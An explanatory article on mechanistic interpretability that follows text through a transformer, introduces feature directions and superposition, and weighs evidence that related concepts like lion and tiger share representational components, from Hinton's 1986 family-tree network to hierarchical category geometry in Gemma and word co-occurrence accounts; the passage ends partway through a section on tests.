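# How language models distribute knowledge across their weights, and why related concepts share representations

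## How a language model holds words and facts

A large language model is a neural network that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Given "The tiger is a large", it produces a score for every word and word fragment in its vocabulary, and "cat" will usually score near the top. Predicting text well takes a lot of information about the world, such as that tigers are cats, have stripes and live in Asia. The model holds this information in one very large collection of numbers, produced by training, rather than in a table with a row for tigers. It uses mostly the same numbers whether the text is about tigers, lions or tax law.

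This leaves two questions for mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside neural networks. The first is where, among all those numbers, a model stores a fact such as "tigers have stripes". The second is why the internal states it computes for "tiger" and "lion" overlap as much as they do. Neither question makes much sense without knowing how a model processes text, and the easiest way to learn that is to follow one sentence through the model.

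### From a sentence to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) lay out the arithmetic in full in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The arithmetic has only a few main steps.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The tiger is a large" might give five tokens, one per word. A less common word like "caracal" could be split into "car", "ac" and "al".

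The model starts by looking up each token's row in a table of numbers called the embedding matrix. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still experiment on, the table has 50,257 rows. Each row is a vector, which is a list of numbers, and has 768 of them. GPT-2 adds the row for "tiger" to a vector that marks the token's position, and the sum is the first hidden state at the second position of the sentence. The values in the hidden state change from layer to layer, but it remains a list of 768 numbers.

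Most of what happens next consists of comparing vectors, which can be illustrated with invented vectors of three numbers each. Let lion be (2, 2, 1), tiger (2, 1, 2) and truck (−2, 2, 1). The dot product multiplies the entries pair by pair and adds up the results. Lion and tiger give 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, while tiger and truck give −4 + 2 + 2 = 0. Longer vectors give bigger dot products, so to compare vectors fairly, one divides the dot product by both lengths. (A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself, which is 3 for all of these.) The result is called the cosine similarity. It is 8/9, or about 0.89, for lion and tiger, and 0 for tiger and truck, whose vectors are at right angles. It ranges from 1, for vectors that point the same way, to −1, for vectors that point in opposite directions. When researchers call two representations similar, they often mean that their cosine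 similarity is high.

Each layer of the transformer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. At the position of "large", one of the layer's several attention heads computes a query vector from the hidden state there, and a key vector from the hidden state at every position so far. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, and the softmax function turns the results into positive proportions that sum to one. The head then adds up a third set of vectors, the values, weighted by those proportions. If "tiger" gets a large share, information about the tiger ends up in the hidden state at "large", from which the model has to make its prediction.

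The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms each position separately. It consists of many neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small, and each neuron has an input vector and an output vector. The neuron takes the dot product of the hidden state *h* with its input vector, passes the result through a simple non-linear function *g* that suppresses negative values, and scales its output vector by whatever comes out. The MLP's output is the sum over all neurons:

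MLP(*h*) = *g*(*h* · in₁) out₁ + *g*(*h* · in₂) out₂ + …

A neuron responds to a pattern in the hidden state and adds a fixed vector, scaled by how strongly the pattern is present.

The model adds the outputs of attention and the MLP to the hidden state rather than replacing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the hidden state after any layer as the original embedding plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added so far. Several layers can therefore each supply part of the same answer.

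Each token in the vocabulary has another vector, called its unembedding. After the last layer, the model computes the dot product of the hidden state at "large" with each unembedding. These dot products are the next-token scores, and softmax turns them into probabilities. If the program picks "cat", it appends that token to the text and runs the computation again for the next one.

### Weights and activations

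The embeddings, the unembeddings and all the matrices inside attention and the MLPs are weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every text. Hidden states, queries and neuron outputs are activations, which the model computes as it processes a text, so their values change from one text to another.

Where a model stores a fact is a question about its weights. If a model completes "The tiger's coat has" with "stripes", something in its weights makes that happen, and it is still there while the model is processing a cake recipe. How a model represents a concept is a question about its activations, and it arises only when the text involves that concept. A researcher may find that the hidden state at "tiger" reliably carries the information "feline" without knowing which weights put it there. Sharing can refer to either activations or weights. Two concepts may produce overlapping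 activations, or, as *Distributed vs. local representation* describes for networks of this general kind, one set of weights may hold many associations between inputs and outputs at once.

Some of a language model's weights are not shared between tokens, because each token has its own embedding row. In GPT-2 small, these rows account for about 38.6 million of some 124 million weights. The proportion tends to be much smaller in large models, whose layers have grown faster than their vocabularies. But a token doesn't always correspond to a single word or meaning. If "caracal" is split into three tokens, starting with "car", no row is specific to the caracal, and the row for "car" is also used in texts about motoring. The token "bank" has one row for both the river bank and the financial one, and only the later layers can distinguish the two meanings.

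No weights between the embedding and the unembedding are dedicated to a particular word. The mixture-of-experts design, which some recent models use, is a partial exception. In these models, each layer has many MLPs and sends each token through only a few of them, so "tiger" and "tariff" may pass through different ones. Each MLP still handles a wide variety of tokens.

### Features as directions

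Researchers usually describe a hidden state in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is about a feline", that the activations carry. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers also use the word more loosely, for single neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary and parts of circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends separating the content, here being about felines, from the vehicle, which is whatever inside the model carries that content. The simplest convention is to use "feature" for the content and "feature direction" for a vehicle that is a direction in the space of hidden states.

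In the earlier example with small vectors, suppose the direction for "feline" is (0.8, 0, 0.6), which has length 1 and lies along none of the three axes. Its dot product with another vector measures how feline that vector is, giving 2.8 for tiger, 2.2 for lion and −1 for truck. Adding the "feline" vector to another vector makes that vector more feline. For truck, adding it twice raises the dot product from −1 to 1.

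The linear representation hypothesis is that hidden states do work this way. In its strong form, every feature a model uses has a direction, and a hidden state is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature in the text. In its weak form, at least some features have directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence on both forms. Experimenters have found directions for sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, refusal and much else. They have also found features that do not fit on a line, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.

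How strongly the circle counts as evidence against linearity depends on what "linear" should mean. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argues that the important properties are that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature makes it stronger, not that each feature is one-dimensional. A circle of weekdays can satisfy both conditions if it is roughly at right angles to everything else. Much of the counter-evidence is weaker under this definition, although Olah expressed little confidence that the definition would last.

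Information in a model may also look non-linear because the researcher is probing for the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues give the example of OthelloGPT, a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues tried to read the board from its hidden states with linear probes, which are simple classifiers based on dot products. Probes for "black" and "white" were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, while probes for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99 percent. The model did encode the board linearly, but researchers had not at first thought to describe the pieces relative to the player.

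Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is in the activations, not that later layers use it. To show use, a researcher has to change the hidden state along the direction and see the output change to match. Barez and colleagues build this into their definition of a feature, which must both predict the concept and causally affect the model's behaviour. They regard the linear hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. This seems about right, since the strong form has clear counterexamples and the weak form is so well supported that it is hardly a hypothesis any more. Nobody can yet predict which features will have a direction in which layer. The mathematical arguments for linearity concern the last layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers.

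### Composition and superposition

If features have directions, we still need to explain how a limited number of neurons can represent them all. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, who in 1989 set out several ways for on-off neurons to represent coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, there are sixteen kinds of object to represent.

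A local code uses one neuron for each combination of color and shape, such as red circles or red squares, for sixteen neurons in all. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, considered this the most straightforward scheme, and it is very flexible. It can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time, and a neuron in the next layer can respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. But it needs many neurons, and the representations of a red circle and a red square have none in common. Olah warns that a linear probe could read "red" off this code without error, by adding up all the neurons for red things, even though the code contains no feature for red.

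A compositional code has one neuron per colour and one per shape, eight in all. It represents each object by activating the neurons for its colour and shape, so a red circle and a red square share the neuron for red. The next layer's response to red therefore carries over to red shapes that never appeared in training. The code can be ambiguous when more than one object is in view. A red circle and a blue square activate the neurons for red, blue, circle and square, and so do a blue circle and a red square. Hinton describes the same problem with a yellow triangle and a blue circle in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*.

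A dense code gives each kind of object its own arbitrary pattern of neuron activity. Four on-off neurons have sixteen patterns, so they can represent sixteen kinds of object. Red circle might be 0110 and red square 1011. The patterns overlap, but the overlap does not reflect what the objects have in common. No linear probe can detect most of the colours and shapes, and the code cannot represent anything in between, such as a purple square with rounded corners. Olah calls this maximal superposition. More generally, superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by letting their representations overlap.

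Olah argues that composition and superposition are different strategies that compete for the same resource, so the three codes are not steps along a single scale from concentrated to spread out. A set of *m* on-off neurons has 2^*m* possible patterns. If *n* features can each be present or absent in any combination, they need 2^*n* patterns, so *n* cannot exceed *m*, and four neurons can hold at most four such features. If items never combine, each pattern can stand for one item, so four neurons can hold sixteen items and twenty can hold over a million. Reading the items out then takes a non-linear step.

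Language falls somewhere between these extremes. A passage about tigers has several features at once, but it rarely also concerns tax law, chess openings and Welsh grammar. Most combinations of features almost never occur, so the patterns they would have needed are free for other uses. Thorpe also described this kind of mixed code, in which neurons A and B together represent green and neurons D and E together represent square. The code can still combine any colour with any shape, but colours share neurons with other colours, and shapes with other shapes.

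In a hidden state, whose entries can take any value, superposition means using directions that are nearly at right angles, since a space of 768 dimensions has only 768 directions that are exactly at right angles to one another. Because the directions overlap slightly, reading one feature also picks up some of the others, which is called interference. For example, if the direction for "cat" is (1, 0) and the one for "happy" is (0.6, 0.8), a happy text with no cat in it gives a reading of 0.6 along the cat direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use this pair of features to show that a feature can be read with a different vector from the one used to write it. Reading with (1, −0.75) gives 1 for cat and 0 for happy, which removes the interference. With more features than dimensions, interference cannot vanish for all of them at once, but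 it can remain small as long as few features are active together. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most *k* of *m* features are active, a number of neurons proportional to *k*² log *m* is enough to read every feature linearly to within a fixed error. For a given *k*, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons, while doubling the number of features active at once requires roughly four times the neurons.

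This proves that superposition is possible, but not that training leads to it. The best-known evidence on that question comes from very small networks. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, describes how Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic made such networks compress many artificial features into fewer hidden units and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active and the network had a non-linear step, it represented more features than it had units. For full-sized language models, Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. Single neurons in these models do respond to several unrelated things, as expected under superposition, but this can also happen when there are enough neurons for all the features.

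Two hidden states may overlap for different reasons. The states for "lion" and "tiger" may be similar because both contain a "feline" component. Those for "tiger" and "tariff" may be slightly similar because the model has more features than dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be orthogonal. Cosine similarity alone does not distinguish between these causes.

### What researchers can see

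Anyone who has a model's weights can inspect them all, record every activation for any text, change any of these numbers and run the model again. Few other sciences have such complete access to what they study. But researchers have no agreed list of the features a model uses. The most common tool for finding them, the sparse autoencoder, learns a large dictionary of directions from recorded hidden states. In 2024, Anthropic used this method to extract 13 million features from one of its Claude models. They included features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but none were found for the small coffee shops and street intersections there that the model could also answer questions about. Olah estimated from this that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) objects that nobody has precisely defined what a complete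 set would be. Some of the missing features may not have names, since, as Barez and colleagues point out, a network can consistently use a category for which people have no word.

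## Related concepts as combinations of shared components

The hidden states for "lion" and "tiger" may overlap because the model builds both from the same parts, such as those for animals, cats and large size, and adds something to tell the two apart. If so, the overlap is useful because whatever the model learns to associate with the part for cats will apply to every cat, including cats not mentioned in the texts it learned this from. Psychologists and computer scientists made this argument in the 1980s about networks with a few dozen units, and researchers have since looked for the same structure in language models.

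### Chimpanzees, gorillas and onions

People who learn that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it a little more likely that gorillas like them too. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart used this example to argue for distributed representations, in which each concept is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. To store the fact about chimpanzees, training changes the weights on the connections that lead out of the active units. Many of the same units are active in the pattern for gorillas, so its effects change in a similar way, without a separate step for drawing analogies.

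Each weight changes only slightly. For chimpanzees, all the small changes push the output the same way and add up. For an unrelated concept, some push it up and others down, so they mostly cancel. Giving every concept a pattern at right angles to all the others would remove the side effects completely, but then the fact about chimpanzees would have no bearing on gorillas. Hinton and his co-authors call the side effect interference when the items are unrelated and it does harm, and generalisation when it helps. (This is interference between facts that share weights, not between features that share a hidden state.)

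Suppose the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions. Its estimate that gorillas like onions should fall, though perhaps not all the way back to where it started. This requires one group of units with the same pattern for every ape and another with a different pattern for each species, not just patterns that are similar overall. Training on the fact about chimpanzees at first strengthens the connections from both groups, because nothing yet shows whether it holds for apes in general. Training on gibbons and orangutans then weakens the connections from the ape group, and the liking for onions stays attached to the units that distinguish chimpanzees. If the other apes had liked onions too, training on them would have further strengthened the connections from the ape group.

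The group of units for apes can consist of units shared by all mammals and units that distinguish apes from other mammals, so more general categories use fewer units. Another set of units can be common to all pets. These sets can overlap, so one animal can belong to several categories.

A network with one unit per concept can also generalise in this way if activity spreads from the chimpanzee unit to the gorilla unit, so that the gorilla unit's connections take effect too. According to the chapter, this design is hard to tell apart from a distributed one, because in both a single concept activates many units. But the designer has to add the spreading to a network with one unit per concept, whereas a distributed network generalises because the patterns for related concepts overlap.

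### Five features and four animals

A small example shows how far a fact spreads. Let the five coordinates of a vector stand for animal, cat, large, striped and maned. Lion is then (1, 1, 1, 0, 1), tiger (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), house cat (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and trout (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). A linear readout for some property, such as having claws, has five weights *w*, all zero at the start, and its output for an animal *x* is the dot product *w* · *x*. One training step on *x*, with *t* as the correct answer, adds a multiple of *x* to the weights:

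*w* ← *w* + η(*t* − *w* · *x*) *x*

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The output for any animal *y* therefore changes by

η(*t* − *w* · *x*)(*x* · *y*).

Only the last factor depends on *y*. The dot products of lion with lion, tiger, house cat and trout are 4, 3, 2 and 1, so a fact learned about lions moves the four outputs in the ratio 4:3:2:1. With η = 0.25 and a correct answer of 1, the outputs become 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

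If the property is "has claws", training on one fact about lions has already brought the outputs for tigers and house cats, which also have claws, at least halfway to the correct value. Trout have no claws, and their output has risen the least. If the property is "has a mane", the tiger's output is 0.75 when it should be 0. A training step on the tiger brings its output back to 0 but also lowers the lion's to 0.44, because the two animals share three features. Alternating steps on lion and tiger gradually corrects the error, with each round leaving 9/16 of the error from the round before.

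The last two columns of the table show the outputs after training on all four animals until the errors vanish. The puma was not in the training set.

| Animal | Vector | After one step on lion | Claws, after full training | Mane, after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tiger | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| House cat | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
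| Trout | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Puma | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.75 | 1 | 0.33 |

For claws, the final weights are (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), so the readout depends only on "cat" and correctly predicts that the puma has claws. For manes, the weights are (0, 0, 1/3, −1/3, 2/3). These fit all four training animals but depend partly on size, so the readout gives the puma a mane value of 1/3 instead of 0. Adding the puma to the training set would move all the weight to "maned". If each animal had its own coordinate instead, the dot products between different animals would be zero, and the readout would have to learn about claws separately for each species.

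In a language model, however, a training step changes weights in every layer, so the vectors for lion and tiger change too. For a small step, the transfer between lions and tigers depends on the dot product of two gradients, one for each animal. Each gradient lists how strongly each weight affects the output for that animal. Shared features tend to make the gradients similar, but the transfer won't necessarily follow an exact 4:3:2:1 ratio.

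### A network that found its own features

The example works because its five features suit the facts. With random vectors, a fact about lions could generalise to trucks as easily as to tigers. Early demonstrations of generalisation had the same weakness because the experimenters chose suitable patterns in advance. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) set out to show that a network could learn the patterns itself.

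The task was to complete statements such as "Colin has aunt …" about two families, one English and one Italian. Each family has twelve people, and the two family trees have the same shape. Together they contain 104 facts, which use twelve relations such as father and niece. Each person has a separate input unit, so the input doesn't encode any similarity between people. These 24 units feed into only six units in the next layer, and the twelve units for relations feed into another six. A layer of twelve units combines the two groups, and a further layer of six leads to 24 output units, one per person. The weights from the 24 people to the first six units are much like a small embedding matrix, with a row of six numbers for each person.

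Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts using backpropagation, which computes how much each weight contributes to the error and is still used to train language models. After 1,500 passes through the data, the network answered all 100 correctly.

The six units for people had recognisable meanings. One mainly distinguished English from Italian people. Most of the others didn't encode nationality, so each English person had nearly the same pattern as their Italian counterpart. Another unit encoded generation, with an intermediate level of activity for the middle one, and another encoded which branch of the family a person belonged to, although the training facts never mentioned generations or branches. None of the six units encoded sex. The network learned features that helped it predict the answer, and a person's sex was redundant because words like "aunt" already determine the sex of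 the answer, which one of the units for relations encoded.

Such features help because they let one rule apply to many facts. For example, a unit in the middle layer might become active when the person is old and the relation joins people of the same age, and then make old people more likely as answers. Hinton calls this a micro-inference. He compares the search for features to the way chemists group substances into acids, salts and bases, which makes chemical laws easier to state.

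Hinton trained the network from two different random starts and tested it each time on the four remaining facts. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Simple associations between people and answers could not have produced this result, because the person in each test question had appeared in training only with other answers, and a method that relied on direct correlations would have favored those wrong answers. Because the two families shared representations, the corresponding person in the other family was also slightly active in all four test cases that Hinton plotted.

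The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce shared components without anyone specifying them. However, it had only eight test answers, and two families with identical trees are an unusually good case for sharing. It also doesn't show whether the same happens in a model trained on text.

### Categories as vectors in Gemma

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to find such components in a language model. It starts from the requirement that adding a vector for "animal" to the last hidden state should make animal words more likely as the next token. This should not affect independent properties, such as whether the text is in English or French. It should also leave the relative probabilities of different kinds of animal unchanged, because a vector that favoured mammals over birds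 would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

Adding a vector *v* to the last hidden state changes each token's score by the dot product of *v* with that token's unembedding, so the odds between "tiger" and "trout" stay the same only if *v* has the same dot product with both. If a vector for "animal" meets this requirement perfectly, then with a suitable choice of origin it has the same positive dot product with every animal word and a dot product of zero with every other word. "Cat" therefore counts as an animal word exactly as much as "dog" does. Because the dot product has a definite size, the category's vector has a length as well as a direction, so categories can be added and subtracted.

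A two-dimensional example illustrates this. Let the unembeddings of tiger, trout and truck be (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0), and let the vector for "animal" be (1, 0). Adding this vector to the hidden state raises the scores of tiger and trout by 1 each and does not change truck's score. The vector for "mammal" is (1, 1), and adding it raises tiger's score by 2 without changing the other two. The difference between the two category vectors is (0, 1), which separates mammals from other animals and is at right angles to (1, 0).

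Park and colleagues prove that in general, provided the vectors exist, the vector for a category is the vector for its parent plus a step at right angles to it. This step distinguishes members of the category from the rest of the parent category, and the parent vector must not affect that distinction. The same holds further down the hierarchy, so the step from animal to mammal is at right angles to the step from mammal to carnivore. A tiger's vector would then be a sum of steps, most of which it shares with the lion.

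What counts as a right angle depends on the coordinates, though. If one doubles the first number in every unembedding and halves it in every hidden state, all the scores stay the same, so the model behaves exactly as before, but the angles between unembeddings change. Park and colleagues therefore use what they call the causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently, such as male or female and English or French, are at right angles. They estimate it by whitening the unembeddings:

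*g*(*y*) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(*y*) − mean of γ)

Here γ(*y*) is the original unembedding of token *y*. Subtracting the mean centres the unembeddings on zero, and multiplying by the matrix Cov(γ)^(−1/2) makes them vary equally in every direction.

"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" also proves that the vectors for mutually exclusive categories form a simplex if the model can give those categories any set of probabilities. A simplex is a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four, and so on. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, moving along it to make fish more likely would also change the odds between mammals and birds. The simplex is at right angles to the vector for "animal".

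To test these predictions, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a hand-built database that arranges word senses by "is a" relations, and Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google with 2,048-dimensional hidden states. They estimated vectors for 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. For each category, they used 70 percent of its words to find a direction along which those words had large, consistent values, then tested it on the other 30 percent. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens, the held-out words' scores also fell to about 0.

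Similarities between categories also followed the hierarchy. Mammal and bird should have similar vectors because both contain the vector for animal, unless the steps from animal to mammal and from animal to bird point in opposite directions and cancel out the similarity. Across the noun hierarchy, nearby categories had higher cosine similarities than distant ones. As predicted, the cosine similarity between a parent and the step from parent to child was close to zero. The same was true for verbs and for nouns in the larger LLaMA-3-8B. Adding the step from plant to animal also had almost no average effect on the choice between mammals and reptiles.

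### How much of the geometry comes from the method

In a space of 2,048 dimensions, almost any two random vectors are nearly at right angles, so right angles alone are weak evidence of meaningful structure. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, applies Park and colleagues' code to emotion words, to categories of unrelated objects, and to animal categories with a random, untrained unembedding matrix. It reports much the same right angles and simplices in all three cases. The vectors for joy and sadness were at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

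The critique's main explanation is whitening, which would make all the unembeddings exactly orthogonal if a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens. Any made-up hierarchy would then pass the test. Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so this holds only approximately, and random vectors typically have cosine similarities of about 1/√2048, or 0.02. The critique's objection to the simplex result is that any three random vectors form a triangle. This objection seems decisive, so the result is very weak evidence of what Gemma has learned.

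The right angles between parents and children are harder to dismiss, because Park and colleagues tested for a related problem. The words in a child category are also in its parent, and this overlap alone can produce a right angle. Suppose all unembeddings are random, so that they are at right angles to each other and have the same length *L*. If the parent vector is the average of *N* of them and the child vector is the average of some of those *N*, then the dot product of the parent with the child is *L*²/*N*, and so is the dot product of the parent with itself. The difference between child and parent is therefore exactly at right angles to the parent. This happens even when the categories are meaningless, such as a parent {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond} with a child {dog, sandwich, running}.

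Park and colleagues therefore estimated each vector again from its own random 70 percent of the words. Now only about 70 percent of the words in the child's sample are also in the parent's. For random unembeddings, the dot product of child and parent drops accordingly, so the cosine similarity between the parent and the step to the child becomes negative, at about −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child. They found values of around −0.2 with shuffled unembeddings, but close to zero with Gemma's real ones. Words left out of the parent's sample evidently contained about as much of the parent vector as words included in it, as expected if the members of a category share a component.

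The evidence for shared components in Gemma's unembeddings is good, but the evidence for their exact geometry is much weaker. The right angles also disappear without whitening. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) obtains nearly the same angles from word statistics alone, so the geometry does not show that the components are there because they are useful.

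### Predictions and limits

If language models do build related concepts from shared components, a model trained on an invented fact about lions should become more likely to repeat it about tigers than about trout. Training on counterexamples should then confine the fact to lions. The model should also be able to immediately represent a new combination of familiar features, such as a striped animal with a mane. Park and colleagues point out that the vectors for animal, mammal and bird all point in similar directions, which could make them hard for sparse autoencoders to separate, but that the steps between levels, such as from animal to mammal, would be easier to tell apart.

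The evidence from Gemma comes from unembeddings, each of which belongs to a single token. The method therefore cannot handle words like "caracal" that the tokenizer splits, or distinguish Tiger the golfer from the animal. Whitening the unembeddings also gives suitable coordinates only for the last layer. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of the earlier layers, where most of the computation happens, as an open question.

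Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, addressed two of these gaps with a different method that works in the middle layers and on names of several tokens. They used four models from the Llama and Qwen families and hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each level of each hierarchy, they estimated a linear map from the hidden state of an item, such as "Tokyo", to the later hidden state of its parent, "Japan". They used the map to find a direction for each parent, then checked which direction best matched a new item. The new items came from separate branches of the hierarchy. For places, they estimated the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. The best match was the correct parent in 74 to 84 percent of cases, depending on the model, against less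 than 2 percent when they shuffled the parents. These figures cover only relations that the models had already answered correctly in a multiple-choice test. The method still made some odd mistakes, such as placing dolphins correctly among the cetaceans but then among the fish.

Both studies treat categories as a tree in which each item has one parent. When a WordNet item had several parents, Park and colleagues used one of them, and Sakata and colleagues chose hierarchies in which no item has more than one. But a house cat is both a feline and a pet, and part of the appeal of the original proposal was that it let an item belong to several categories. A tree also doesn't specify what distinguishes an item from its parent category. In the five-coordinate example, lions and tigers differ in mane and stripes, which other animals can also have. In Gemma, the difference between big cat and tiger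 could include a component for stripes that zebras share, or it could be an arbitrary vector unique to tigers. The WordNet results are compatible with either.

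## Shared representations as a result of which words occur together

"Lion" and "tiger" both occur near words such as "prey", "cub" and "zoo", and that may be enough on its own to make their representations overlap. On this view, training compresses a huge table of which words occur near which others. Words with similar rows in the table get similar vectors, so compression alone produces the geometry of categories. The representations of cats would share a component even if it never helped a model to generalise from lions to tigers.

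The argument is easiest to state precisely for word embedding models, which are older and much simpler than transformers. These models learn one vector per word from co-occurrence alone.

### Word vectors as a compressed table

The best-known of these models is word2vec, from 2013. Its training moves a window along a text, raises the dot product between the vectors of words that appear in the window together, and lowers it for pairs picked at random. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that the dot products then approach a definite quantity, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words minus a constant:

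PMI(*i*, *j*) = log( *P*ᵢⱼ / (*P*ᵢ *P*ⱼ) )

Here *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words *i* and *j* near each other, and *P*ᵢ *P*ⱼ is what that probability would be if the words occurred independently. Training therefore amounts to factorising a matrix with a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary. It finds a short vector for each word so that the dot products match the matrix entries as closely as possible.

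Nava and Wyart use a close relative of PMI, the normalised co-occurrence matrix *M*:

*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ *P*ⱼ) / ( ½ (*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ *P*ⱼ) )

An entry is 0 if the pair co-occurs as often as chance predicts and 1 if it co-occurs three times as often. It is always between −2 and 2, and for pairs near chance it is almost equal to the PMI.

A simplified word2vec, with one vector per word, minimises the squared error between the vectors' dot products and this matrix. The best solution comes from the matrix's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern that assigns one number to each word, and multiplying the matrix by it only scales the pattern, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Patterns with large eigenvalues account for most of the matrix. The best *d*-dimensional solution keeps the *d* patterns with the largest positive eigenvalues. A word's coordinate for each pattern is its number in that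 pattern times the square root of the eigenvalue.

Compression like this would lose too much if the matrix had no simple structure. *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015) noted that about 300 dimensions are enough to approximate the PMI matrix of a whole vocabulary, and that nobody had explained this theoretically.

### Broad splits before fine ones

To get from word vectors to categories, Nava and Wyart need one fact about text, which is that words close together in the WordNet hierarchy co-occur more often. They counted pairs of nouns in English Wikipedia that were up to sixteen nouns apart, with more weight for nearer pairs. They then averaged *M* over pairs at each distance *d*, the number of "is a" links between the two words. The average falls roughly exponentially, and they fitted the curve

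*f*(*d*) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235 *d*).

A noun and its direct hypernym, at distance 1, have a value of about 0.57, which means they occur together 1.8 times as often as they would by chance. Siblings, at distance 2, have a value of about 0.166, or 1.2 times chance. At distance 4 the value is 0.014, barely above chance. The value at distance 0 is high because a noun that has just appeared is very likely to appear again.

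Nava and Wyart illustrate the consequences with a tree of seven words. "Organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". For the four words at the bottom, the matrix has 1.967 on the diagonal, 0.166 for siblings and 0.014 for every other pair. It has four eigenvectors:

| Pattern | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
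| All alike | + | + | + | + | 2.16 |
| Plants against animals | + | + | − | − | 2.11 |
| Flower against tree | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1.80 |

Multiplying the flower's row by the second pattern gives an eigenvalue of 1.967 + 0.166 − 0.014 − 0.014, or about 2.11. The third pattern gives 1.967 − 0.166, or 1.80. The broad split has the larger eigenvalue because it puts siblings, the words that co-occur most, on the same side.

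With all four dimensions, the flower's vector is about (0.74, 0.73, 0.95, 0), the tree's is (0.74, 0.73, −0.95, 0) and the bird's is (0.74, −0.73, 0, 0.95). The cosine similarity of flower and tree is only 0.08. If there is room for only the first two dimensions, flower and tree have the same vector and a cosine similarity of 1, while flower and bird are still almost at right angles. Siblings co-occur only slightly more often than chance, and most of their overlap in two dimensions comes from having too few dimensions to separate them.

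In this small matrix, the broad split's eigenvalue is only slightly larger than those of the fine splits, but the difference grows with the number of words below the broad split. If we add "organism", "plant" and "animal", the same curve gives eigenvalues of about 3.47 for the pattern in which all words have the same sign, 2.71 for plants against animals, and still 1.80 for each sibling split.

Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for any tree in which every node has two branches, provided that *M* depends only on distance. Swapping the two branches below a node changes no distances, so it leaves the matrix unchanged. One can therefore choose eigenvectors of only two types. Some treat all words on the same level alike, and the others contrast the two branches below a single node and are zero elsewhere. If *f* is also positive and decreasing, the largest eigenvalue belongs to a pattern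 with the same sign for every word. The leading contrast below a higher node then has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the leading contrast below a lower one. This is because the matrix for contrasts in a small subtree is a corner of the matrix for a bigger subtree, and extending a symmetric matrix in this way cannot lower its largest eigenvalue.

A word embedding with few dimensions would therefore separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and lions from tigers only near the end. The proof also covers trees with more branches per node, as long as all nodes on a level have the same number. WordNet is not that regular, so the result is only approximate for real words.

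### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

The proof does not account for the scatter around the curve, which is large because many words co-occur for reasons unrelated to the hierarchy. Nava and Wyart therefore tested the prediction on vectors computed from actual Wikipedia counts. They kept 11,735 nouns that had a clear main sense and were a single token in Gemma-2B, gave each a vector of 2,048 numbers, and sampled thousands of fifteen-word trees from WordNet. For each tree, they compared the space spanned by the first *k* eigenvectors with the space predicted from the fitted curve. A score of 1 means the two spaces coincide, and random vectors would score *k*/15 on average.

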